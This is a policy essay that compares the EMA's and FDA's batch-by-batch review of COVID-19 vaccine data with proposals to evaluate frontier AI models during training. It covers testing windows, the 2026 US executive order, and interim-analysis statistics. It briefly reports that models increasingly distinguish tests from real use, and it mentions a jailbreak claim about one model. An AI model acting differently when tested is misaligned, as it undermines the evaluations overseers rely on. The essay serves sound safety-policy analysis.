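# Rolling review of AI safety evidence during training, on the model of COVID-19 vaccine review

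## How vaccines and AI models are normally tested before release

In a rolling review, a regulator reads the evidence on a medicine in batches, as the developer produces it, and gives a verdict only when the file is complete. The practice became widely known in 2020, when the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began reading data on COVID-19 vaccines while the large trials were still running. As a result, they had little left to review when the last results came in.

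Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, also let outsiders test them for safety before release. These outsiders usually start late and test only briefly. They could instead follow the vaccine regulators' example and start reviewing evidence while the model is still in training.

### The ordinary path of a vaccine

Vaccine tests normally run one after another. According to the European Medicines Agency's public guide *COVID-19 vaccines*, the company starts in the laboratory, where it makes small quantities, looks for a formulation that stays stable to the end of its shelf life, and checks in cell cultures and animals that the vaccine provokes an immune response. It then tests the vaccine in people in three phases. Phase I enrolls 20 to 100 healthy volunteers to check whether the vaccine behaves as the laboratory work predicted and is safe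 enough for a larger study. Phase II enrolls several hundred, mainly to study doses and common side effects. Phase III enrolls thousands, compares the vaccine with a placebo or another treatment, and measures how well it protects people. It also detects side effects too uncommon to appear among a few hundred volunteers.

Testing in this order protects volunteers, because a company that discovers a bad dose in phase I has given it to dozens of people rather than thousands. It is also slow, and the regulator's full assessment ordinarily starts only at the end. Wagner, Hildt and colleagues at the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, the German vaccine regulator, write in *Accelerated Development of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2021) that regulators usually accept only complete dossiers.

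Once the complete file is in, EMA has at most 210 "active" days to assess it, not counting days spent waiting for the company. EMA's scientific committee normally sends the company a list of questions around day 120 and stops the clock until the company answers. It can send a second list, of outstanding issues, around day 180 and stop the clock again. The whole review can therefore take much longer than seven months. For COVID-19 products, EMA cut the limit to less than 150 working days, and rolling review let the agency start its assessment before the application arrived.

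Even in the ordinary procedure, regulators see evidence about an unfinished product. They have to approve the clinical trials, and Wagner and colleagues explain that the manufacturing process is not yet final at that stage. The Paul-Ehrlich-Institut accepts preliminary specifications and interim stability data for a trial, and the company tightens them later. But the licence covers one particular product as the application specifies it. Before then, the company mostly changes how it makes the vaccine. The active ingredient given to phase III volunteers is, by design, the one the company hopes to sell.

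After a vaccine is approved, EU law requires monitoring for as long as it is in use, because some side effects are so rare that they emerge only after millions of people have had it.

### How developers build a model, and when outsiders see it

An AI model of this kind is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into stages and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

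The first large training run is called pre-training. The developer feeds the model enormous amounts of text, images or other data, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour and skills by training it further on chosen examples, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. They then build the model into a product, adding safeguards, such as filters that block harmful requests or answers, and often "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and use tools. Public release comes last, though companies use many models internally before then, which is called internal deployment.

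These stages only loosely resemble the phases of a vaccine trial. Phases I to III are safety tests, each of which has to go well enough to justify the next. Pre-training and post-training are manufacturing steps, and a developer can generally move from one to the other without a regulator's agreement. The training stages also overlap and repeat. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so much of what a safety tester would want to know may not exist yet when pre-training ends.

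AI has one advantage over vaccines for early review. Developers save copies of the weights throughout training, and each copy, called a checkpoint, is a working model that reviewers can test. The version the developer intends to release is the last of many checkpoints, so a reviewer could start testing before it exists.

In practice, outside reviewers mostly start late. Their main tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as help with a cyberattack. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the published evaluation reports and found that external testers had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which tells developers how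 they can meet their duties under the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

A week is enough to run existing tests and find the obvious problems, but rarely enough for elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability through better prompts, tools or extra training. The same survey found that testers with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build tools for the model at hand or even re-run tests that failed for technical reasons. If such a tester finds no dangerous capability, that is weak evidence that there is none. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, a problem that more time would only partly solve.

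Those examples date from 2025, and some companies have since agreed to host evaluators on their premises. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) stated in September that third-party evaluations had mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment.

The survey of access lists two drawbacks to giving testers longer. A longer window may delay the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 business days, so that the version tested differs from the one customers get. Testers who want more time have to either start earlier, on a version that will change, or delay a model that is ready.

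### The 2026 argument over delay

Developers and their allies object most to the second option, and in 2026 their objection became central to American AI policy because of Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) recounts that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that Mythos could carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network with some reliability. The attack would take people about 20 hours.

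On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an executive order on such models. Models would be released after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, a think-tank analysis, reports that the technology industry and other parts of the White House objected. President Trump postponed one signing ceremony over worries that a similar policy could weaken the American lead in AI. He signed an order less than two weeks later, on 2 June, according to Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026).

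The resulting order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, differs greatly from drug approval. It gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency assigns this label based on classified tests of cyber capability. The developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The order states that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

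The window lasts at most 30 days and has no minimum; earlier drafts had 90 days, CyberScoop reported. The 30 days run up to the first release to trusted partners, although the Associated Press described them as days before public release. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the text the same way. The two dates can be weeks apart if a developer serves selected customers first. It is hard to tell from outside how the window works in practice, because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News (2026).

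Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes pre-approval, had already argued that developers often measure their cycles in months while federal reviews run on slower and less flexible timelines. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, he also rejected the FDA comparison outright, on the ground that a model is an information product, closer to publishing than to a pill, and warned that foreign developers would carry on regardless. His example of a slow process is aircraft certification, which takes five to nine years. That is a poor guide to a 30-day window, or to the voluntary period of two or three weeks before general release that Ball and Frazier had suggested. His point about cycles is much stronger against a review as long as EMA's 210 days, because a model's successor might well be ready by the time the review ended.

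On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names the government knew. OpenAI objected that such a process "keeps the best tools from users" and should not become the long-term default. It released the models generally 13 days later, on 9 July. A White House official denied having cleared anything, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted". The agencies were still designing the framework at the time, so this case provides little evidence of how the 30-day window performs.

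It is also unclear how much of those 13 days was spent on testing. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) complains that outsiders do not know what made the restricted models too dangerous to release or what would have made them safe enough, and calls the arrangement a licensing system in disguise. Cato opposes pre-approval in general, but the complaint about criteria does not depend on that position. Rolling review can only save time that reviewers would otherwise spend reading and testing at the end. If a release is delayed because officials have not decided what criteria a model must meet, reviewing the evidence earlier will not help much.

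### Proposals to begin earlier

Developers' own safety policies already provide for testing during training. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared three companies' policies in an early study, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and found that they typically schedule evaluations during training as well as before and after deployment. Developers run most of these tests themselves, with outsiders in a supporting role. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses regulators who may one day authorise deployment, and suggests that evaluations could run during as well as after frontier training runs to spot threats sooner. Another proposal, modelled on aircraft certification, would have a regulator authorise a large training run before it began and monitor it from then on.

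Other proposals resemble rolling review in name or in spirit. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* proposes a shared timetable of training, evaluation and approval for all frontier companies. This would pace the industry, but the paper does not address how a reviewer should assess the evidence on a single model. Embedded assessments would provide continuous scrutiny from inside the company, mainly of how developers use and control their models internally.

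As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for vaccine-style rolling review of AI that specifies which evidence arrives in which batch, what a reviewer may conclude from each batch, and how those conclusions combine into a verdict on the final model. This may be partly because such a review fits AI poorly. Carpenter (2024), who examined whether FDA-style approval suits frontier AI, lists the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one of the problems. That difficulty is worse when review starts before the product is finished, because evaluators test intermediate checkpoints that will not be released.

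The dispute over Claude Fable, a second Anthropic model, points to another problem, the lack of a public procedure for reconciling early assurances of safety with later objections. By Londoño's account, Anthropic said that it had tested the model with government officials and received assurances that it was safe. The Commerce Department nevertheless barred foreigners from using it in June, which effectively forced it off the market for a time. Another private company had claimed that the model could be jailbroken, meaning that its safeguards could be bypassed.

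In a rolling review, reviewers would sign off on each batch of evidence before training ends, recording a provisional conclusion that the evidence is adequate. The value of the review depends on whether evidence from an early checkpoint stays valid for the final model, and on what happens to the sign-offs already given when it does not.

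## How the European Medicines Agency reviewed vaccine data in batches

In a rolling review, EMA's scientific committee for human medicines adopts an "interim opinion" on each batch of data, usually with questions for the company. An interim opinion is the nearest European equivalent of a provisional sign-off, but it does not approve the batch and commits the agency to very little. The committee decides whether a vaccine's benefits outweigh its risks only once, based on the whole file.

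EMA based its rolling review procedure on its experience of the 2009 influenza pandemic, according to its annual report for 2020. It used the procedure for remdesivir, an antiviral drug, before using it for any COVID-19 vaccine. The first vaccine review, of AstraZeneca's product, began on 1 October 2020, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. EMA began reviewing the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine five days later.

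### Who could enter

A company needed permission to start sending data. EMA relies on assessors from the national medicines agencies, and a group of experts now called the Emergency Task Force decides which products they should spend time on. The current rules, in EMA's *Acceleration of regulatory procedures during public health emergencies* (2025), set six conditions. The product must be likely to contribute substantially to dealing with the emergency, and the emergency must be severe enough to justify the speed and the use of assessors. Clinical data must already show that the product can work in principle, and there must be no known problem that would clearly prevent a positive outcome. Inspections must be feasible. The dossier and the manufacturing plans must be mature enough for EMA to expect a complete application within about four months.

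The company also supplies a timetable for submitting each section of the dossier. The task force can withdraw a product's eligibility at any time, for instance if the data do not arrive as planned. Eligibility also lapses if the public health emergency ends.

Those rules date from 2025. In 2020, EMA announced that the committee had opened the Pfizer-BioNTech review based on preliminary laboratory and early clinical results, which suggested that the vaccine triggered antibodies and T cells. Trials with thousands of volunteers were already running, so the review began late in the vaccine's development, when the companies had chosen one candidate and were waiting to learn how well it worked.

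### What happened to each batch

The company and EMA agree beforehand what each package will contain and when it will arrive. Under the current rules, a package contains the new data, an overview, and the company's answers to a cumulative list of questions still open from earlier cycles. The list keeps a question open after the committee has closed the cycle in which an assessor raised it. The lead assessors and the task force can also ask for more data between packages.

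Two lead assessors from different national agencies, the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur, take charge of each medicine. Wagner and colleagues explain that in an ordinary review the assessors' teams write separate reports, all the national authorities can comment, and the committee merges the reports into one. EMA compressed this process for the Pfizer-BioNTech batches. The rapporteur circulated a first report to the whole committee, on which every member state has a seat. The two lead assessors then circulated a joint, updated version, the task force discussed it the next day, and the committee adopted its interim opinion a few days after that. For the first batch, the committee did so in writing, within 24 hours. The official timetable lists separate first reports from both lead assessors only after the formal application.

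EMA's *COVID-19*, the notice that announced its fast-track procedures, gave the length of a review cycle as around two weeks, depending on the amount of data. The two Pfizer-BioNTech cycles took 31 and 23 days. The two-week figure fits only the first step, the rapporteur's initial report, which took 16 days in one cycle and 12 in the other. Comments, revisions and discussion took up the remaining time.

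The cycles have no fixed number and continue until the committee, on the task force's advice, considers the data complete enough and invites the company to apply formally. EMA then handles the application on a shortened timetable, whose length depends on how much of the data its assessors have not yet seen.

When EMA opened the first vaccine reviews, it warned that starting "does not mean that a conclusion can be reached yet". Assessors can judge early whether an animal study was sound or a factory's controls were adequate, but they cannot say whether a side effect is acceptable until they know how much illness the vaccine prevents. That evidence came last, from the large trial.

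### The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, date by date

EMA's *Assessment report Comirnaty* (2021), named after the vaccine's brand, is the public record of this review. The task force confirmed in July 2020 that the vaccine was eligible and agreed on 25 September to start the review. BioNTech, the applicant, submitted the first package on 5 October, and the review began the next day.

That package held non-clinical data, which come from laboratory and animal studies. The committee adopted its interim opinion on 6 November. BioNTech submitted the second package the same day. It held quality data, which describe what the vaccine contains and how the companies make and check it. The second interim opinion followed on 30 November, the day the formal application arrived. EMA started the formal procedure on 1 December, and the committee recommended authorisation on 21 December.

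Neither package covered the trial in people, which was the most important evidence. In practice the batches were less tidy than the procedure suggests, because EMA also received data outside the two dated packages. The timetable leaves out additional submissions that the company made during the assessment, according to a footnote. On 1 December EMA (2020) stated that it had already looked at results on effectiveness and initial safety data as they emerged from the large trial. The companies described a similar sequence, according to The Pharma Letter's *BioNTech and Pfizer submit formal COVID-19 vaccine application to EMA* (2020), with non-clinical data and part of the manufacturing data submitted first, then clinical data as it came in.

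While the assessors reviewed the data, inspectors examined a contract research organisation in Germany in early November and assessed two American manufacturing and testing sites remotely between 20 November and 2 December. Their findings on the American sites came out on 15 December, less than a week before the committee's opinion.

Manufacturing also took up much of the final part of the review. EMA's working party on biological medicines had met once about the second package, in November. It met again on 15, 16 and 18 December, and the company gave it an oral explanation on the 16th. The interim opinion of 30 November was therefore not an approval of the manufacturing data. One question still open after it was how much of the vaccine's mRNA was intact.

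The review took 76 days, from 6 October to 21 December, and only the last 20 came after the formal procedure began. The 76 days include the company's time as well as EMA's, whereas the ordinary limit of 210 days covers only EMA's. The committee finished eight days before the 29 December deadline that EMA had announced on 1 December.

The figure of 20 days overstates how much time the early start saved. If EMA had waited for the application and then needed the same 76 days, it would have finished in mid-February 2021, so starting early brought the opinion forward by eight weeks at most. The saving was probably smaller, because assessors with a complete file could have read the laboratory and manufacturing data at the same time. The rest of the difference from 210 days came from working faster, with extraordinary meetings, very short deadlines and priority over other medicines.

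Regulators in the United States and Britain still decided sooner, and critics called EMA slow. Wathion (2023), EMA's deputy executive director until 2021, attributes the gap to manufacturing in a personal account, *EMA's response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. EMA's opinion covered the production of all batches, so the committee wanted assurance that larger-scale production would give a consistent product. The American authorisation initially relied on the FDA checking test results for each batch, and the British one covered a limited number of batches. The application dates explain the American case more simply. By the dates listed in *Comparison between European Medicines Agency and US Food and Drug Administration* (Ghadanian and Schafheutle, 2023), the FDA received its request for this vaccine ten days before EMA did, and each agency took 21 days from receipt.

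### The other vaccines, including those that never finished

Eight vaccines had entered rolling review by May 2021. The application and authorisation dates below come from Ghadanian and Schafheutle, who count from the day EMA received the application, so the Pfizer-BioNTech row shows 21 days rather than 20.

| Vaccine | Rolling review began | Formal application | Outcome | Days from application to authorisation |
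|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | October 2020 | 11 January 2021 | Conditional authorisation, 29 January 2021 | 18 |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | October 2020 | 30 November 2020 | Conditional authorisation, 21 December 2020 | 21 |
| Moderna | November 2020 | 30 November 2020 | Conditional authorisation, 6 January 2021 | 37 |
| Janssen | December 2020 | 15 February 2021 | Conditional authorisation, 11 March 2021 | 24 |
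| Novavax | February 2021 | 16 November 2021 | Conditional authorisation, 20 December 2021 | 34 |
| CureVac | February 2021 | None | Company withdrew in October 2021 | – |
| Sputnik V | March 2021 | None | No authorisation | – |
| Sinovac | May 2021 | None | No authorisation | – |

Three more vaccines, one from Sanofi and GSK, one from Valneva and one from Hipra, entered rolling review later and obtained authorisation in 2022 and 2023. In total, eight of the eleven vaccines were authorised, which matches Wathion's count.

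Three of the reviews ended without a decision. CureVac withdrew after a disappointing result in its large trial, and the developers of Sputnik V and Sinovac's vaccine never submitted a formal application. These outcomes don't mean that the procedure failed, since a review that can end only in approval would be worthless. But calculations of "days to approval" leave out these three reviews and the work that assessors put into them.

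The last column can mislead even about the successes. Novavax's 34 days do not include the nine months between the start of its rolling review in February and its application in November. The agency had started early but still had to wait for the developer. EMA now accepts a product for rolling review only if a complete application is expected in about four months. That condition would exclude a product as far from ready as Novavax's was, but only if someone could foresee the delay.

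Among the other four vaccines, those with a longer rolling review tended to need less time after the application. Moderna had only about two weeks of rolling review before it applied, and EMA then needed 37 days. AstraZeneca had more than three months, and EMA needed 18 days. Pfizer-BioNTech and Janssen fall in between on both counts. This pattern is consistent with early reading replacing late reading, but four vaccines are too few to prove it, and Novavax is an exception.

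### What else made the vaccines fast

Rolling review let EMA read evidence earlier, and a separate tool, conditional marketing authorisation, let the EU approve a vaccine with less complete data. The EU can grant this authorisation to a medicine that meets an unmet need if the benefit of having it immediately outweighs the risk of incomplete data. The available data must still show that the medicine's benefits exceed its risks, and the company must supply the remaining data by set deadlines. The authorisation lasts one year and is renewable. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine received one while its main trial, planned for 44,000 people, was still running, and the company had to complete the trial.

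Rolling review and conditional authorisation are separate tools, though people often confuse them because all five vaccines authorised by February 2022 used both. A regulator can read evidence early without accepting less of it. Ghadanian and Schafheutle's records include three antibody treatments for COVID-19 that went through rolling review and then received standard authorisations, 30 to 42 days after application. Before the pandemic, conditional authorisation did not reliably save time. The same study cites earlier research which found that conditional reviews took longer than standard ones between 1995 and 2016. Companies often turned to conditional authorisation only when their data proved too weak for standard approval.

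The nearest thing to a control group for rolling review is two older drugs, tocilizumab and anakinra, whose makers asked EMA in July 2021 to extend their use to COVID-19. Neither is listed as having had a rolling review. Tocilizumab took 133 days from application to approval and anakinra took 162, compared with 18 to 42 days for the new vaccines and treatments that had a rolling review. This suggests that rolling review shortened the time to approval, but an extension for a drug already on sale is a different kind of application and may have had lower priority.

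Rolling review by EMA accounted for at most a small part of the time saved on the COVID-19 vaccines. *Future-Proofing European Pharmaceutical Regulatory and Market Access Practices Based on EU Learnings* (Claessens, Beirne and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual length of clinical development and approval at 10 to 15 years, and the COVID-19 figure at one to two. Even if rolling review caused the entire gap between 76 and 210 days, it would have saved less than five months.

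Other factors saved more time. *Overview of approved COVID-19 vaccines in the EU* (Zethelius, Rubin and colleagues, 2025) cites new vaccine technologies, above all mRNA, and the high number of infections, which let large trials produce results very quickly. Such trials can't compare the vaccine with the placebo until enough volunteers fall ill, and in late 2020 this didn't take long. Developers also overlapped the trial phases. Governments ordered doses in advance, so manufacturers could expand production before they knew whether regulators would approve the vaccine. The advance orders shortened the wait after approval but did not speed up the review. Sweden began vaccinating on 27 December, six days after the committee's opinion.

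EMA also cut the time for scientific advice on study design from 40–70 days to at most 20, and waived the fee. Many developers used this service, but BioNTech did not seek such advice from the committee for its vaccine, so faster advice cannot explain the speed of the first approval.

### The cost in assessors' time

Rolling review produced earlier verdicts, but regulators told Claessens and colleagues that it required more staff and more total time per dossier, and they questioned whether this was the best use of people. Several policymakers and advisers complained that companies had submitted immature data. An industry interviewee conceded that if a company submits too soon and the product then fails, the assessors have wasted their time.

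The study rests on 16 interviews in 2022 with 18 people, ten from industry and only three from medicines regulators, so it cannot measure the extra work, but other evidence also suggests there was some. HMA-EMA's *COVID-19 Lessons learned*, a joint review by EMA and the heads of the national agencies, counts 58 rolling review packages for COVID-19 medicines of all kinds: 9 in 2020, 31 in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 6 in early 2023. Over the same period EMA handled 13 initial applications for authorisation, one of which the company withdrew. That is more than four packages per application, though some were for products that never reached the application stage. EMA's *COVID-19 Lessons Learned*, a presentation of the agency's conclusions, lists the maturity and predictability of submissions among the things to improve.

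EMA reduced its checks on other medicines so that experts could focus on COVID-19. A second lead assessor normally writes an independent report to guard against one team's mistakes. EMA's *Additional measures to allow experts to focus on COVID-19 activities* kept this report for COVID-19 products but temporarily dropped it for most other new medicines, though not for very complex ones. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) called rolling reviews "resource-intensive" but found that EMA had contained the effect on most of its other work, apart from delays to inspections. The auditors examined whether EMA's analysis was thorough and followed the rules, not whether its recommendations were justified.

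Rolling review burdened companies with paperwork, since every package needs its own application form, overview and set of answers. EMA also introduced a fee of €148,400 for a rolling review, half the basic fee for a full application, according to Pink Sheet's *Pandemic Expected To Drive Rolling Review Upsurge At EMA*. In exchange, companies learned of problems while they could still correct them. One interviewee from industry praised regulators for "largely sitting alongside us" while the company analysed its trial data.

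Another participant saw a danger in this closeness, warning that regulators who follow a product continuously may blur the line between evaluating it and helping to develop it. Only one of the 18 participants raised the point, and the study reports no case in which this distorted a decision. EMA's structure gives some protection, because the lead assessors cannot authorise anything themselves and the full committee has to adopt the opinion. But the committee depends heavily on reports by those assessors, who have spent months in conversation with the company.

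Everyone Claessens and colleagues interviewed wanted rolling review in the next health emergency. Most of the policymakers and advisers thought it too expensive for routine use, while industry representatives wanted to keep it available for particular products. Wathion reports that companies were pressing hard for wider use, and writes that the European network is "not at all equipped" to provide it without substantially more staff and money.

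### Phased review in the new EU medicines law

The European Commission had already included the idea in its 2023 proposal to reform EU medicines law, calling it "phased review". EMA could offer a phased review outside an emergency for a medicine likely to bring an exceptional advance against a serious disease. The company would submit a complete data package for each module of the dossier, and EMA could suspend or cancel the review if the data proved immature. This is narrower than the 2020 process, in which assessors accepted partial manufacturing data and trial results as they emerged. It also addresses the complaint about premature submissions.

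The reform is not yet in use, so rolling review remains an emergency procedure. Parliament and the member states reached political agreement on 11 December 2025, and the compromise text appeared on 6 March 2026, according to the law firm Sidley's *EU Pharma Package*. The negotiators may have changed the details of phased review. EMA expected the law to enter into force in 2026 and to apply from 2028, according to its *Reform of the EU pharmaceutical legislation*, last updated in June 2026.

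## How the FDA reviewed vaccine data before and after the formal request

The FDA allowed emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020 and granted a full licence in August 2021. Only the licence application was formally a rolling submission, meaning that the company sent in parts before the whole was ready. The emergency review had no counterpart to EMA's dated packages and interim opinions. The FDA instead read data early through the file that a company must keep with the agency while testing a new medicine on people in the United States.

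### Seven months of contact before the request

An emergency use authorization lets people use an unapproved medical product during a declared emergency, and requires less proof than a licence. The FDA must find it "reasonable to believe" that the product may be effective, that its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and that no adequate approved alternative is available. For COVID-19 vaccines, officials promised to ask for more evidence. Peter Marks, who headed the FDA centre responsible for vaccines, called the standard an "emergency use authorization-plus", with substantial information about efficacy (Mezher, 2020, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*).

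Pfizer opened its trial file, an investigational new drug application, on 22 April 2020. A week later the FDA told the company that it saw no reason to block the trial. Pfizer's *Correspondence Regarding Meetings*, a log of its dealings with the agency, records the exchanges that followed. In mid-May Pfizer sent an outline of a separate trial to measure efficacy, and the FDA returned comments two weeks later. Pfizer then decided to combine that study with the smaller trial it was already running. Pfizer and the FDA met about the combined design on 26 June, a month before the large phase began.

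Manufacturing followed the same pattern. Pfizer described its planned manufacturing data in July and received written answers in August. It met the FDA about its factories in September and replied to further questions in October. The FDA also commented in August on the laboratory and animal studies that Pfizer planned to submit for a licence. By 18 November, two days before the emergency request, Pfizer had reached submission number 139 in the trial file. Some submissions were routine, such as a request to approve the name Comirnaty, so the number better reflects how often Pfizer and the FDA were in touch than how much evidence the FDA had read.

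In October the agency made part of this practice a recommendation. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2020) asked developers to describe their manufacturing in detail at least one month before requesting authorization. It also encouraged them to notify the agency within 24 hours of any interim trial analysis they planned to base a request on.

The FDA could not review the decisive results in advance because they did not yet exist. Pfizer's request included trial data up to 14 November, six days before the company filed it.

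### The two-month rule

The October guidance also set out what a vaccine would have to achieve. Its efficacy in a placebo-controlled trial had to be at least 50%, with the lower end of the confidence interval above 30%. The FDA wanted well over 3,000 vaccinated people followed for at least a month for serious side effects, and generally at least five severe COVID-19 cases in the placebo group, to check that the vaccine did not make the disease worse. The most disputed item was a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, which meant that at least half of the participants had to have reached the two-month mark.

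Marks explained the choice two days later, as Mezher (2020) reported in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*. He said the reactions that worried the agency, such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves, tend to appear within six weeks to two months of vaccination. He conceded that the rule was "not perfect" and that monitoring would have to continue after release. FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) gave a second reason, that two months was the shortest period that could give some confidence that protection would last.

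The rule made authorization before the 3 November presidential election very unlikely, as CBS News noted in *FDA issues new vaccine guidance that pushes approval past election*. According to RAPS's *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House* (2020), the guidance came out amid reports that the White House had blocked it, and hours after the FDA had disclosed some of the same advice in papers for a public meeting. KUNC (2020) reported that two unnamed administration officials denied that anyone had blocked the guidance and said it had simply gone through review.

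The guidance was not legally binding, and companies could use another approach if they satisfied the law. But once it was public, a company or official who wanted a lower standard would have had to argue for it openly. Philip Krause and Marion Gruber, two senior FDA vaccine officials, wrote that month that confidence in a vaccine would depend on the rigour of the criteria, including the length of follow-up (Krause and Gruber (2020), in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*).

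On 9 November BioNTech (2020) announced that the vaccine appeared more than 90% effective and that the companies would not file until they had the two months of safety data the rule required, probably in the third week of November. They filed on 20 November, eleven days after the announcement. The rule may not explain the whole wait, because Pfizer was also still preparing manufacturing data.

When evidence arrives in pieces, whoever decides that there is enough of it has already seen the early results. The FDA had published the figure it required five weeks before the very strong result of 9 November, so it only had to check whether the company had reached that figure. Without it, the FDA would have had to defend each further day of waiting while infections were at record levels.

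Even that check took some judgement. Pfizer first enrolled about 30,000 people and later added roughly 14,000 more. Of all vaccine recipients, only 43.9% had at least two months of follow-up by 14 November, so the median fell short. Among the 37,586 participants who had enrolled by 9 October, the share was 50.6%. The FDA accepted this second group as meeting the standard because it was larger than the trial originally planned and the shortfall came from the gap in enrolment. It also reviewed the safety data on everyone else. This seems fair, since the late recruits added information and it would have been odd to penalise Pfizer for including them. Still, the agency had set the length of follow-up in advance but not which participants to count, and that choice determined whether the trial met the standard.

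### Early reading and early looks at the result

A regulator's early reading of batches and a trial's planned interim analysis both happen before the evidence is complete, but only the interim analysis is an opportunity to declare that the vaccine works. A toxicology reviewer who reads an animal study in August can't do that. In an interim analysis, a committee of independent experts examines the trial's main result at a point chosen beforehand, while the companies' trial staff still do not know who received the vaccine, and the trial can succeed at that point.

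Each such look gives an ineffective vaccine another chance to appear effective by luck. If a trial has four looks, each with a 2.5% risk of a false success, the total risk could approach 10%. In practice it would be lower, because each look includes the cases from the one before, but it would still exceed 2.5%. Testers who rerun a safety test on successive checkpoints face the same problem.

Pfizer at first planned an interim analysis after 32 participants had fallen ill with COVID-19. Fortune (2020) reported that the plan was controversial among medical experts and that other vaccine developers intended to wait longer. BioNTech stated that the companies dropped the 32-case analysis "after discussion with the FDA", but didn't give the reason. The reason may have been the one in the FDA's October guidance, where the agency wrote that interim analyses should ideally come when the trial could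 also satisfy the other criteria. The trial would probably have reached 32 cases well before its safety follow-up was long enough. A positive result at that point could not have supported a formal request, but it would have added to the pressure for one.

The remaining interim analyses were planned for 62, 92 and 120 cases, with a final analysis at 164. By the time the companies had finished their discussions with the FDA, there were 94 cases, so the committee skipped the 62-case analysis and reviewed all 94 cases in its first analysis on 8 November.

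Pfizer (2020) described the rule for success in a briefing document for the FDA's advisers. Vaccine efficacy is 100% × (1 − IRR), where IRR, the illness rate ratio, is the rate of illness in the vaccine group divided by the rate in the placebo group. The calculated probability that true efficacy exceeded 30% had to be above 99.5% at an interim analysis or above 98.6% at the final one. Pfizer's statisticians chose these thresholds to keep the risk of a false success across all the analyses at 2.5%. The FDA's memorandum gives the final threshold as 99.5%, but the difference did not affect the outcome. If the vaccine had been only 30% effective, about 41% of the 170 cases in the final analysis, or some 70, would have occurred in the vaccine group, but only eight did.

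The plan also let Pfizer stop the trial at either of the first two looks at the data if the chance of eventually showing efficacy had dropped below 5%.

Checks for harm followed a much looser rule than checks for success. A team that knew who had received the vaccine examined severe COVID-19 cases as they came in, and checked other reports for possible additional cases at least weekly. The team would trigger the stopping rule if cases were split so unevenly between the groups that chance alone would produce such a split no more than 5% of the time, and an alert if that figure fell below 11%. Frequent checks at these thresholds are bound to raise some false alarms. It still makes sense to check for harm more often than for success, because a false alarm causes delays, while a false finding of success could lead to millions of people receiving a useless vaccine.

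Reviewing data in batches avoids the problem of repeated looks only if the regulator makes a single decision based on the whole file. If reviewers could approve a product after any batch that happened to look good, each batch would become an interim analysis without the statistical correction for repeated looks.

### Twenty-one days in late 2020

Pfizer submitted its request on 20 November. The review memorandum lists 14 FDA staff, including a chair and a project manager. The others covered clinical data, toxicology, statistics, the product, the factories, monitoring after release, data integrity, inspection of trial sites and labelling. Dividing the file this way lets reviewers work at the same time, and the agency had been corresponding with Pfizer about several of these subjects since the summer.

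The main result came from 36,621 participants with no sign of earlier infection. Eight people in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group fell ill with COVID-19 at least seven days after the second dose, which is an efficacy of 95.0%. There was a 95% probability that the true efficacy lay between 90.3% and 97.6%.

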